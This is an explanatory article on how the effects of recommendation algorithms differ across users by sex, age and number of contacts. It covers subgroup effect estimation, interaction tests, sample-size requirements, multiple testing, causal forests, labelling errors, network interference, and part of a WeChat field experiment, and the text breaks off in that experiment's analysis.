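# How the effects of recommendation algorithms differ by sex, age and social-network size, and what that means for fairness

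## What recommenders do and what a subgroup effect is

A recommender is software that selects and ranks the items or people a service shows each user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or buy. Recommenders fill the home pages of video sites, the feeds of social networks, the suggestion rows of online shops and lists of potential friends. Companies change them constantly and often judge a change by its mean result across all users, which can rise even if some users gain nothing or are worse off. Researchers therefore also compute results for separate groups, often defined by three traits that platforms tend to record: sex, age and network degree (the number of contacts, friends or followers a user has).

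### From candidates to feed

A large platform has too many items to score them all for every visit, so its recommender works in stages. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe these stages at Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube. The software first gathers candidates, including posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked or commented on, and posts from strangers. A model then scores the candidates, and a last step assembles the feed, spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the same three stages for online shops and advertising. The stages are becoming less separate, though. Lipkina (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, reports a test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers that followed them.

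Past behaviour enters most visibly at the scoring stage. X (2026) has published the code for its "For You" feed, where a model takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In a made-up example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10, and a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it. The post scores (1 × 0.1) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.2. If engineers double the weight on replies, it scores 0.3, and posts this user is likely to reply to move up the feed. For someone who never replies, the predicted probability of a reply is close to zero for every post, so the order of their feed hardly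 changes. The same change in weights therefore alters some people's feeds much more than others'.

The platform then records whether the user clicks, watches or scrolls past, and adds this to the data the model uses for its next predictions. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that the feedback a personalised system receives depends on what it did earlier. If a recommender never shows someone cookery videos, it collects no evidence on whether that person would have watched them.

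### Average effects and subgroup effects

Suppose a platform replaces an old algorithm with a new one. Every user has two potential outcomes: Y(1), say the number of clicks in a week under the new algorithm, and Y(0), the number in the same week under the old one. The difference between them is the effect on that user. Nobody can observe it, because a user gets only one version at a time. A randomised experiment gets round the problem by assigning versions by chance, so that the people on each version are alike apart from luck. The difference between the two means then estimates the average effect,

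E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over all users. The subgroup effect is the same mean within one group g:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g].

Statisticians call this a heterogeneous or conditional treatment effect. *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025) defines it in the same way, with a whole profile of traits in place of a single group. The average effect is simply the subgroup effects weighted by each group's share of users. Here is an invented platform with two groups of equal size:

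| Group | Clicks per week, old algorithm | Clicks per week, new algorithm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (half of users) | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| B (half of users) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All users | 15 | 17 | 2 |

The average gain of 2 clicks doesn't match the effect in either half. The difference between the two subgroup effects, here 4 clicks, is the interaction estimate. Measuring it precisely requires regression and a large sample.

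An analyst who had data only from the new algorithm would see the table's 20 clicks in group B and 14 in group A, and might conclude that the change had helped group B more, even though group B's mean did not change. Bi and colleagues warn against confusing the level of an outcome with the effect of a treatment in this way. The effect of 4 clicks in group A is also a mean, so individual effects may differ and some people in the group may have lost clicks.

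The average can also be 2 with a much worse split than this one, for example if 90% of users gain 3 clicks and 10% lose 7.

In *Examining User Heterogeneity in Digital Experiments*, Somanchi, Abbasi and colleagues (2023) measured how often effects differed by user trait in 27 experiments at a large online marketplace. The experiments covered 1.76 billion user sessions, with purchases as the main outcome. Many traits, including demographic ones, were associated with statistically significant differences in effect in 10% to 20% of the experiments. That is two to four times the rate expected by chance at the 5% significance level they used. For each of these traits, though, most experiments showed no detectable difference.

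### The choice of baseline and outcome

The measured effect of a recommender depends on what it is compared with. Companies usually test a new version against the one already running. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) randomised more than 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat and compared articles chosen by an algorithm with articles shared by the user's friends. A recommender can also be compared with a chronological feed, which puts the newest post first, or with a recommender that uses no personal data.

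Whether an algorithm's effect differs between groups can depend on the baseline. Suppose users with few contacts click on 4 articles a week when friends supply the feed, 9 under an old algorithm and 10 under a new one, while users with many contacts click on 8, 9 and 10. Compared with the feed supplied by friends, the new algorithm adds 6 clicks a week for users with few contacts and 2 for users with many. Compared with the old algorithm, it adds 1 for both groups. Both comparisons are correct, so a claim such as "the algorithm helps less-connected users most" is incomplete without the baseline.

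A baseline may also consist of different things for different groups. On WeChat, when friends' articles ran out, the platform filled the feed with articles chosen by the algorithm. Huang and colleagues note that their comparisons with the algorithm therefore understate the true gap. The understatement is presumably larger for people with few contacts, who would tend to run out of friends' articles sooner.

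A recommender can affect several outcomes. Exposure is what the recommender puts on the screen. Engagement is what the user does with it, such as clicking or commenting. Posting and wellbeing are separate outcomes, and someone can read more while posting less. A group can rank high on one outcome and low on another. In the WeChat experiment, the algorithm showed women articles that were less novel than those they saw through friends' sharing, but it made them more likely to click on the novel articles they did see.

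Optimising for one measure of use can lower another. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, total video views fell when YouTube began to maximise watch time in 2012, and time on Facebook fell when the platform began to favour comments and reactions in 2018. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) offers the explanation that people tend to end intense sessions sooner. After either change, whether a group of mostly silent watchers ranked above or below a group of frequent commenters would probably have depended on the metric.

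Platforms' logs measure wellbeing even less directly. *Better Feeds*, a report by a Knight-Georgetown Institute expert group, argues that clicks and likes are weaker signals of long-term value to the user than other evidence platforms could collect. If so, the group whose clicks rise most may not be the group that benefits most, which matters for judging fairness.

### Why the same algorithm affects groups differently

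Four mechanisms account for most of the differences that researchers propose or find.

One factor is the amount of history the system has on a user. In the extreme case, known as the cold-start problem, a new account has no past behaviour to predict from. Short histories cause a milder version of the same problem. Bi and colleagues explain that a model that pools data across people pulls its estimate for a person with little data towards the population mean, while the estimate for a person with a long record can differ more from that mean. This is statistically sensible, but it means that light users get something close to what the typical user would like.

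Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to favour items that are already popular. These items collect more clicks, which lead the model to recommend them even more widely. The bias does little harm to users with mainstream taste, and users with a long history can partly escape it. Users with unusual taste who don't visit often are likely to be served worst.

The third mechanism is how much content a user's contacts supply. A recommender can usually choose from fewer friends' posts for a person with thirty contacts than for a person with five hundred. Which contacts to count depends on whether the platform has two-way ties, as between friends, or one-way ties, as between a fan and a celebrity. On a one-way network, the accounts a user follows supply the feed, while the user's followers are an audience, and a person may have many followers but follow few accounts, or the reverse. The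 mechanism also depends on how the platform uses connections. Facebook draws heavily on them, whereas TikTok's main feed doesn't use its friend network, according to Edelson, Haugen and McCoy.

Finally, people respond differently to the same list. Part of the WeChat experiment isolated this effect by showing two groups of users articles that their friends had shared. Only one group saw a social cue, a label naming the friends who had endorsed the article. The label did not change which articles were selected, so any effect had to come through the reader's response. The label raised engagement with novel articles more among women, older people and those with fewer contacts.

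### Does the trait cause the difference?

Sex and age are not themselves among the four mechanisms. A woman's feed may differ from a man's because she has used the app for less time or has fewer contacts on it. So showing that the algorithm's effect differs between women and men does not show that being a woman causes the difference.

An invented example shows how the first can be true and the second false. Suppose an algorithm adds 5 clicks a week for anyone with few contacts and 1 click for anyone with many, whatever their sex. Suppose also that 75% of the women and 25% of the men on the platform have few contacts. The effect for women is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 clicks, and for men 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. A perfectly run experiment would show that women gain twice as much as men, even though women and men with the same number of contacts gain the same amount.

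Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, puts the distinction into potential outcomes. Write S for the trait, with S = 1 for women and S = 0 for men. The first claim compares people as they are:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 1] − E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 0].

The second claim gives each potential outcome two arguments, the algorithm and the trait, and asks what would happen if the trait itself changed:

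E[{Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)} − {Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)}].

Randomising the algorithm is enough to estimate the first quantity, because chance decides which version each user gets within each sex. Estimating the second requires a further assumption, because nobody assigned users' sex at random. Researchers typically have to assume that they have measured every relevant difference between the women and men on the platform, and then adjust for those differences.

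Epidemiologists call the first of these ideas effect modification and the second interaction (De Stavola and Daniel, 2016, *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology*). The two are easily confused, partly because "interaction" is also the usual statistical word for a term in a regression. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of 107 studies of effect modification, found that 23 of them described their analysis only in terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

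Which claim matters depends on the decision. A platform that wants to know whether a redesign leaves women worse off needs only the first claim, and should not adjust the difference away, because women in the example above do gain 4 clicks and men 2. To change the gap, the platform needs to know what produces it, and in the example it would work on the number of contacts.

Platforms usually record sex or gender as whatever the user picked from a profile menu. Some people leave the field blank, some enter something untrue, and a menu with two options fits some users badly. Such errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller than they are. If one in ten accounts in each labelled group belongs in the other, true effects of 4 and 0 will be measured as 3.6 and 0.4.

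Age and number of contacts are often correlated. People gain contacts over the years they have an account, and the number also depends on how many of their classmates, colleagues and relatives use the same service. People in mid-career may have the most contacts on an app that workplaces rely on, while young people may have the most on an app that teenagers adopted first. Huang and colleagues split their users by one trait at a time (sex, age or number of contacts), so a gap between age groups in their results could partly reflect a difference in contacts.

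## Estimating effects for subgroups in field experiments

In a field experiment, a platform assigns versions of its recommender to real users by chance. Analysts then usually estimate the subgroup effects with a single regression:

Y = α + βT + γG + δ(T×G)

Y is the outcome, say clicks in a week. T is 1 for users on the new algorithm and 0 for users on the old one, and G is 1 for women and 0 for men. (An error term, omitted here, absorbs everything else that varies between users.) The four combinations of T and G give four means:

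| | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (G = 0) | α | α + β | β |
| Women (G = 1) | α + γ | α + β + γ + δ | β + δ |

So α is the men's mean under the old algorithm, β is the effect on men, and γ is the women's mean minus the men's under the old algorithm. The interaction estimate, δ, is the effect on women minus the effect on men. On the invented platform from the previous section, group A went from 10 clicks to 14 and group B stayed at 20. With G = 1 for group A, the regression gives α = 20, β = 0, γ = −10 and δ = 4.

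When the groups are coded 0 and 1, β is the effect for the group coded 0, not the average effect. Here β is 0, although the average effect is 2 clicks. If the groups are the same size, coding them as −0.5 and 0.5 makes β the average effect. It also makes the estimate of β more precise. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) simulated 1,000 observations with each coding. The standard error of β was 0.63 with −0.5 and 0.5 but 0.89 with 0 and 1, because the second coding uses only half the data to estimate β. The standard error of δ was 1.26 with both.

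Running separate regressions for women and men gives the same two effects as the joint regression. According to *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms*, the main difference is that separate regressions estimate the leftover variation for each group, while the joint regression pools it. The joint regression also works with a continuous trait. If G is age in years, δ is the change in the effect per year of age, assuming the effect changes as much between ages 20 and 30 as between 60 and 70.

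### Testing the difference between two groups

An analyst who has only the two subgroup effects, E₁ and E₂, and their standard errors can still test the difference:

z = (E₁ − E₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, add that the samples should be large and that the two estimates must come from different people. The formula can therefore be used to compare women with men, but not women with all users, because the second group includes the first.

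Many researchers don't test whether the effect differs between groups. They test it in each group separately, find it significant for men and not for women, and conclude that the algorithm works better for men. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, illustrates this mistake with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. These could be the effects for men and women. The effect of 25 is significant (p = 0.012) and the effect of 10 is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so z is only 1.1. A true effect of 25 in both groups, or of 10 in both, would fit these data reasonably well.

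Altman and Bland give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. In trials where the women's average age was under 60, treated women had 33% fewer fractures (p = 0.03). In trials with older women, the reduction was 12% (p = 0.22). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so these results are not good evidence that the treatment works only for younger women. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that even results with p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 from two identical experiments are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, before allowing for the noise in both. The research blog Data Colada lists comparing p-values among the likely reasons so many small studies report interactions.

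The opposite mistake is to conclude that two effects do not differ because their confidence intervals overlap. For example, effects of 10 and 5 clicks, each with a standard error of 1.5, have 95% intervals of 7.1 to 12.9 and 2.1 to 7.9. The intervals overlap, but the difference between the effects is significant (z = 5/2.12 = 2.4).

### How many users it takes

Suppose an experiment has N users, half on each version and half of them women, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ within each of the four cells. The average effect compares two means of N/2 users each, so its standard error is

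√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction estimate is a difference between two differences and combines four means of N/4 users each:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error. Halving a standard error takes four times as many users, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs a sample four times the size. If it is half as large, the analyst must halve the standard error once more, which brings the factor to 16. Gelman works through three cases in *“You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction,” explained* (2023):

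| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The figure of 16 is a rule of thumb that assumes the interaction is half the size of the average effect, and several readers of the 2018 post asked why it should be. Gelman answered that this is a reasonable starting point when a treatment works similarly for most people. For recommenders, it may be too pessimistic for some traits. An algorithm that makes up for a shortage of friends' posts could have nearly all its effect on people with few contacts, in which case the last row of the table is more accurate.

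Where the rule does apply, an ordinary experiment is unlikely to detect the difference. Companies often size a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. An interaction half as large, with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the chance of a significant result is about 10%. The estimates that do reach significance are also too large, because only an overestimate can reach it. In Gelman's simulation, they averaged more than three times the true value.

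Even large platforms can have too few users to detect differences between subgroups. Suppose 10% of a shop's users buy something in a given week, and a new algorithm raises this by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting the average effect with 80% power takes about 2.8 million users, and detecting a gap of 0.05 points between women and men takes about 45 million. The 27 marketplace experiments that Somanchi and colleagues studied had 6.8 million users on average. Small groups require even larger samples. If people over 60 are 10% of users, the interaction has 3.3 times the standard error of the average effect. Detecting a gap as large as the average effect then takes 11 times as many users as detecting the average effect, instead of 4 times, and detecting a gap half that size takes 44 times as many, instead of 16.

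Finding no significant difference between women and men is weak evidence that the effects are equal, unless the confidence interval for the difference is narrow. Gelman recommends giving up on statistical significance for most interactions and reporting the estimate with its uncertainty.

### Many groups, many tests

Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on groups that do not differ, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) describe this problem at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*. They simulated 30 groups of users with no true effect in any of them, tested each group separately, and found "significant" effects in three.

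The number of comparisons in an experiment depends on the number of versions and metrics as well as the number of user groups. *Decoding ML Decision* (2026), on decisions about large ranking systems, describes A/B tests (randomised experiments) with several new versions and several metrics at once. Three versions, ten metrics and twelve user groups would make 360 comparisons, about 18 of them significant by chance at the 5% level. At Snap, each experiment produces results for hundreds or thousands of metrics.

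The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 groups, a p-value has to fall below 0.05/30 = 0.0017. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5%, but it misses many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The analyst chooses an acceptable rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th one with a threshold of (k/m) × q. The procedure flags the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and every smaller one. For five subgroups with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60 and q = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it flags three subgroups. Bonferroni flags one, and uncorrected testing flags four.

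Xie and colleagues applied the procedure by country to a new app layout, with q = 0.2. The effect was below average in English-speaking countries and above average elsewhere. The team had not realised until then that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. The procedure's guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in particular ways. Tests by country meet this condition because each user is in only one country. To find out which traits matter (age, gender, how often someone posts), the team used a different method. It adds an artificial copy of each trait and keeps only the traits that predict the effect clearly better than their copies do.

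Pre-registration addresses the problem earlier. Researchers publish the groups, outcomes and tests before they see any results, so they cannot pick the most striking of many comparisons afterwards. They also need to specify the age cutoffs, since they could otherwise split the sample at 30, 40 or 60. Data Colada gives the caricature of a researcher who gets p = 0.14, splits the sample at the median age of the participants' fathers, and gets p = 0.048.

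Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) report in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to register a trial's subgroups in advance. The practice was still spreading in economics when they wrote. They found that 40% of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals reported at least one subgroup analysis. They argue that testing only registered subgroups wastes information when researchers have detailed data on every participant.

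Some statisticians prefer to adjust the estimates rather than the p-values. They pull each group's estimate towards the average effect, and they pull noisier estimates more strongly. Bi and colleagues describe the same pooling for users with short histories. Suppose the average effect is 2 clicks and true group effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A tiny group's estimate of 10, with a standard error of 4, shrinks to about 2.5, while a large group's estimate of 4, with a standard error of 0.5, shrinks only to 3.6.

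### Several records from one user

Corrections for multiple testing cannot fix p-values that were wrong to begin with. Somanchi and colleagues simulated experiments in which no trait changed the effect, so a valid test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of traits. Separate uncorrected tests flagged 30% to 36%. Tests with the Bonferroni correction flagged 16% to 30%, and those with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction flagged 18% to 31%. The researchers' own method, which adjusts for a user's other traits and for other experiments running at the same time, flagged 7% to 11%.

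One common source of p-values that are too small is treating many records from one person as if they came from many people. A platform may have a year of weekly click counts for every user, 52 records each. Someone who clicks a lot in January probably clicks a lot in June too, so the later records add less information than new users would. Statisticians measure the overlap with ρ, the correlation between two records from the same user. When the platform assigns versions by user and everyone has m records, the variance of an estimated effect grows by a factor called the design effect:

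1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 52 weekly records per user and a modest ρ of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 51 × 0.05 = 3.55, and standard errors grow by its square root, about 1.9. An interaction that appears to have a z of 2.5 therefore has a z of about 1.3. An analyst who ignores the repetition and tests at the 5% level will find an interaction about 30% of the time when none exists. Collecting more weeks helps less and less, because at this ρ no number of records from one user can provide more information than 20 independent records.

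The marketplace experiments averaged 65.4 million sessions from 6.8 million users, or nearly ten sessions per user. Analysts can account for correlation between sessions from the same user either by reducing the data to one number per user or by computing clustered standard errors.

Averaging over sessions and averaging over users can give different estimates for a subgroup. A session average gives daily visitors more weight than monthly visitors, while a user average weights them equally. If an algorithm helps frequent visitors more than others, and a larger share of men than women visit frequently, the effect for men will look larger per session than per user.

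### Letting the data choose the groups

Comparing women with men will miss an effect that is large only for, say, new users over 50 with few contacts. A causal forest searches for such combinations automatically. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens developed the causal trees that make up the forest.

1. The analyst divides the users at random into two halves, one for building a tree and one for estimating effects.
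2. In the building half, the software tries many possible cuts, such as under 30 against 30 and over, or fewer than 50 contacts against 50 or more. It keeps the cut that best separates users with different effects, then does the same within each side until the groups would become too small. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
3. The software sorts the held-out half into the leaves by their traits. The effect in each leaf is the difference between its held-out users on the new algorithm and its held-out users on the old one.
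4. The software repeats all this on many random subsamples and averages the results, so that every combination of traits gets an estimated effect.

The held-out users in step 3 help keep chance differences from being mistaken for real ones. Suppose the true effect is 2 clicks for everyone. Among hundreds of possible ways to split the users, one will show an effect of 4 clicks on one side and 0 on the other by chance, and the software will choose it. Estimating the effects again on the same users would give the same 4 and 0, while the held-out users would show about 2 on both sides.

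With a causal forest, an analyst can find, for example, that an effect drops sharply for users with fewer than 50 contacts, or that age matters only for new users, without choosing the cut-off in advance. Researchers have used one on the Chinese video app Kwai. However, the method needs a lot of data. Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, warn that such algorithms can miss real differences when there are many traits and the sample is small. Chernozhukov and colleagues add that the forest's confidence intervals are proven valid only when the number of traits is very small.

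Their own approach does not require accurate predictions for individual users. The analyst trains any prediction model on half of the users and uses it to predict the effect for each user in the other half. The analyst then sorts these users by predicted effect into, for example, five equal groups and measures the actual effect in each group by comparing users who got different versions of the algorithm. If the predictions are worthless, the five effects will be about the same. If the effects are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 clicks, most of the benefit goes to a fifth of users. Finally, the analyst compares the traits of the top and bottom groups, such as their average age or share of women.

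A single random division of the users could give a favorable result by chance, and a researcher could keep redividing them until one did. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random divisions and report the median estimate. They double the median p-value to account for the extra uncertainty, so a median of 0.02 becomes 0.04.

Peysakhovich and Lada (2016), in *Combining observational and experimental data to find heterogeneous treatment effects*, tried to reduce the amount of experimental data needed. Facebook had tested a new way of recommending pages on about 400,000 users. The researchers also used 60 days of records from 120 million users to measure how closely each person's time on the site followed the number of posts from pages they liked. This correlation is a biased estimate of the effect of posts on time spent, since big news raises both. It can still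 correctly rank people by how strongly they respond, and if it does, the experiment is needed only to convert the ranking into effect sizes. In the Facebook test, the ranking predicted who responded more.

Among more recent papers, *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025) uses clustering to discover subgroups, and *Decoding ML Decision* defines an effect for each combination of user, version and metric. Any effect estimated for an individual is still a prediction based on data from people with similar traits.

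Researchers who use these methods still need to compare groups they named in advance. In the previous section's example, women gained twice as much as men only because more women had few contacts. A forest run on that platform's data might split on the number of contacts and never on sex. Only a direct comparison would then show the gap between women and men, though the forest would help explain it.

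### Relative and absolute effects

Suppose a new algorithm raises the share of users who click on a health article from 10% to 12% among men and from 40% to 44% among women. Women gained more in absolute terms (4 percentage points against 2), but men gained more in relative terms (20% against 10%), so either group could accurately be reported as the main beneficiary.

Such a conflict can arise whenever groups start from different levels, as women and men or light and heavy users usually do. Unless there is no effect, equal relative effects then mean unequal absolute effects, and vice versa. If both groups had gained 20%, for example, their absolute gains would have been 2 and 8 points.

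A test for interaction has the same problem. With a yes-or-no outcome, the regression at the start of this section compares effects in percentage points, but many analysts use logistic regression, which compares odds ratios. The odds ratios are 1.23 for the men and 1.18 for the women, so the men now have the larger effect and the gap nearly disappears. *Standard measures of differences between outcome rates are problematic*, a comment on a medical article, gives the example of an intervention that cuts one group's rate of harm from 12.7% to 5.0% and another's from 21.7% to 10.0%. The second group's reduction is larger in percentage points (11.7 against 7.7) but smaller in relative terms (54% against 61%).

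Absolute effects are usually more useful for decisions about people, because they show how many users in each hundred gained something. Relative effects can be better for applying a result to a platform with different baselines. Readers can convert between the two only if the study reports the baselines.

### Wrong and missing labels

The shrinkage that wrong labels cause, mentioned in the previous section, follows a simple formula. Let e₁ be the share of accounts labelled as women that belong to men, and e₂ the share labelled as men that belong to women. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how people respond, then

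measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap.

If 10% of users in each of two equal groups are assigned to the wrong group, the measured gap between the groups shrinks to 80% of the true gap. Detecting the smaller gap takes 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many users, on top of the factors of 4 and 16.

Labelling errors shrink the measured gap between groups more when one group is small. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are over 60, and the platform has the wrong age group for 5% of the users in each group. It then labels five older users as younger and 45 younger users as older. Nearly a third of the 140 accounts labelled as over 60 are wrong, and the measured gap is only about two thirds of the true one. Such errors could partly explain a finding that an algorithm affects older people much like everyone else.

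Some platforms infer sex or age from behaviour when the profile field is empty, and the errors may well be related to the outcome. If a platform infers sex from what people watch, it classifies women who watch what men typically watch as men. The analysis then compares people with different viewing habits rather than women with men, and the estimated difference in effects can be too large or too small.

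Dropping users with no label is safer, but the estimate then covers only users who filled in the field. It is sound for them because assignment to algorithms is still random within that group. People who leave the field blank may be newer or more careful about privacy, and may respond differently. Analysts can at least treat them as a separate group and report the effect on them. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, note that on many platforms researchers may not even know whether users are old enough to consent to an experiment.

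### When users affect one another

Labelling errors are less of a worry for network degree, because platforms count contacts themselves. The difficulty is interference, where one user's outcome depends on which version another user received. Suppose a new algorithm shows Anna a good article and she sends it to Ben, who is still on the old algorithm. Ben's clicks rise too, so comparing the two versions understates the benefit. All the formulas above assume there is no interference.

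Interference tends to grow with network degree because each contact is another route for it. When half of all users get the new algorithm, someone with 10 contacts has about 5 on it and someone with 200 has about 100. This can badly distort comparisons by degree. Suppose the new algorithm adds 5 clicks a week for whoever has it, and each contact on it adds another 0.1 through sharing, whichever version the recipient has. In the experiment, people with 200 contacts get about 10 extra clicks from their contacts on either version, so these cancel out and the measured effect is 5. The measured effect is also 5 for people with 10 contacts, so the analyst reports no interaction between the algorithm and degree. Once the platform gives everyone the algorithm, people with 200 contacts gain 5 + 20 = 25 clicks a week and people with 10 gain 5 + 1 = 6.

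The experiment could not have revealed this directly, because almost nobody in it had all their contacts on the new algorithm, as everyone does after the launch. If each user has an independent 50% chance of getting the new algorithm, a person with two contacts has a 25% chance that both are on it. Taylor and Eckles point out that with 10 contacts, the chance that all of them are on it is below 1% (about one in a thousand).

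A platform can reduce interference by randomising clusters, which are sets of users mostly connected to one another, and giving everyone in a cluster the same version of the algorithm. Most of a person's contacts then have the same version as that person, so the experiment comes closer to comparing a network where everyone has the new version with one where nobody does. Some ties still cross between clusters. People with many contacts probably have more of these ties, so the correction is likely to be weakest for the users most exposed to interference.

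Randomising by cluster makes estimates less precise, because users in the same cluster resemble each other and share the same news and events. The design effect from repeated records applies again, with m as the number of users in a cluster. For a million users in clusters of 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.01, it is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Standard errors are 3.3 times as large, and the experiment is about as precise as one that randomised 91,000 unconnected people. The loss of precision can differ by trait. Where each cluster contains both women and men, events that affect the whole cluster largely cancel out when the two groups are compared. But people tend to befriend others of a similar age, so older users may be concentrated in a few clusters, which would make the estimate for them especially noisy.

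When whole clusters get the same version, experimenters also cannot tell how much of the effect came from the user's own feed and how much from other people's. Taylor and Eckles describe a two-stage design to separate the two. The platform first draws a share between 0% and 100% for each cluster, then assigns that share of its members to the new algorithm, so users on the same version differ in how many of their contacts have it. Both designs depend on a correct map of who influences whom, and a list of friends may be a poor one. Taylor and Eckles note that Facebook's ranking algorithm decides which posts people see, so two friends may never see each other's posts.

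## The WeChat experiment on algorithms and friends

Top Stories is a channel inside WeChat that recommends articles. It began with articles that users' friends had shared, and WeChat later added an algorithm that chooses articles itself. In January 2022 Huang and colleagues tested these two sources against each other on 2,141,267 users and compared the effects by sex, age and number of connections.

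### The three feeds

For two weeks, each user got one of three feeds.

- The algorithm group (713,774 users) saw articles that WeChat's software picked on the basis of their behaviour.
- The cue group (713,761 users) saw articles their friends had shared, newest first, with a social cue naming those friends.
- The no-cue group (713,732 users) saw friends' articles in the same order, without the names.

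A user shares an article by tapping a "wow" button. According to *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (2021), only direct contacts can see a wow, and clicks are private, so users can open an article without their friends knowing.

Neither the algorithm group nor the no-cue group saw friends' names, so comparing them gives the effect of how the articles are picked. Comparing the cue group with the no-cue group gives the effect of showing friends' names.

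The randomisation looks sound. The three groups matched on twelve traits and habits recorded before the experiment, and a fourth group, which had the same feed as the cue group, behaved similarly to that group. Interference between participants was probably small, since fewer than 10% of their contacts were in the experiment.

### Measuring novelty

WeChat's staff sort articles into 60 topics, such as education, religion and society. Huang and colleagues compared each article's main topic with the topics the user had clicked on in the month before the experiment, and classed the article as non-redundant if its topic was not among them. Users had clicked on an average of 12.5 articles that month.

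Their other measure uses Shannon entropy, which is higher when a person's clicks are spread more evenly over more topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the person's clicks that went to topic i. The marginal diversity of a new article is the entropy after adding it to the person's clicks, minus the entropy before.

Suppose someone clicked on three education articles and one sports article last month. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25) = 0.56. The next article could change it in three ways:

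| Next article | Shares of clicks afterwards | Entropy | Marginal diversity | Non-redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4/5, 1/5 | 0.50 | −0.06 | No |
| Sport | 3/5, 2/5 | 0.67 | +0.11 | No |
| Religion | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.95 | +0.39 | Yes |

The sports article is redundant, but it still makes this person's reading more varied.

Both measures depend on how much someone clicked before. If the same person had clicked on 30 education and 10 sports articles, the religion article would add only 0.10 to the entropy. For someone who clicked on nothing all month, every article is non-redundant. Light users therefore tend to score higher on novelty whatever they read.

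Huang and colleagues also tried a graded version of non-redundancy, 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of articles the user had clicked on in that topic. An article scores 1 if the topic is new, 1/2 after one earlier click and 1/4 after three. The average results were similar.

### Less novelty shown, more novelty clicked

The algorithm showed people slightly fewer new topics than the friends' feeds did, yet the articles people clicked on were more novel. These are the average effects compared with the no-cue group:

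| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm | Effect of adding cues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy of articles shown | −1.31% | No significant effect |
| Marginal diversity of articles shown | −0.0016 | No significant effect |
| Non-redundancy of articles clicked | +2.82% | +0.68% |
| Marginal diversity of articles clicked | +0.0051 | +0.0017 |

The percentages are probably percentage points, because the paper's charts plot the entropy difference of 0.0051 as 0.51%.

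Users in all three groups avoided unfamiliar topics. The odds of a click on a non-redundant article were only about half the odds for a familiar one (an odds ratio of 0.518). To see whether the algorithm weakened this tendency, Huang and colleagues used a logistic regression across all the articles that appeared on users' screens:

log odds of a click = α + β₁A + β₂N + γ(A×N) + controls

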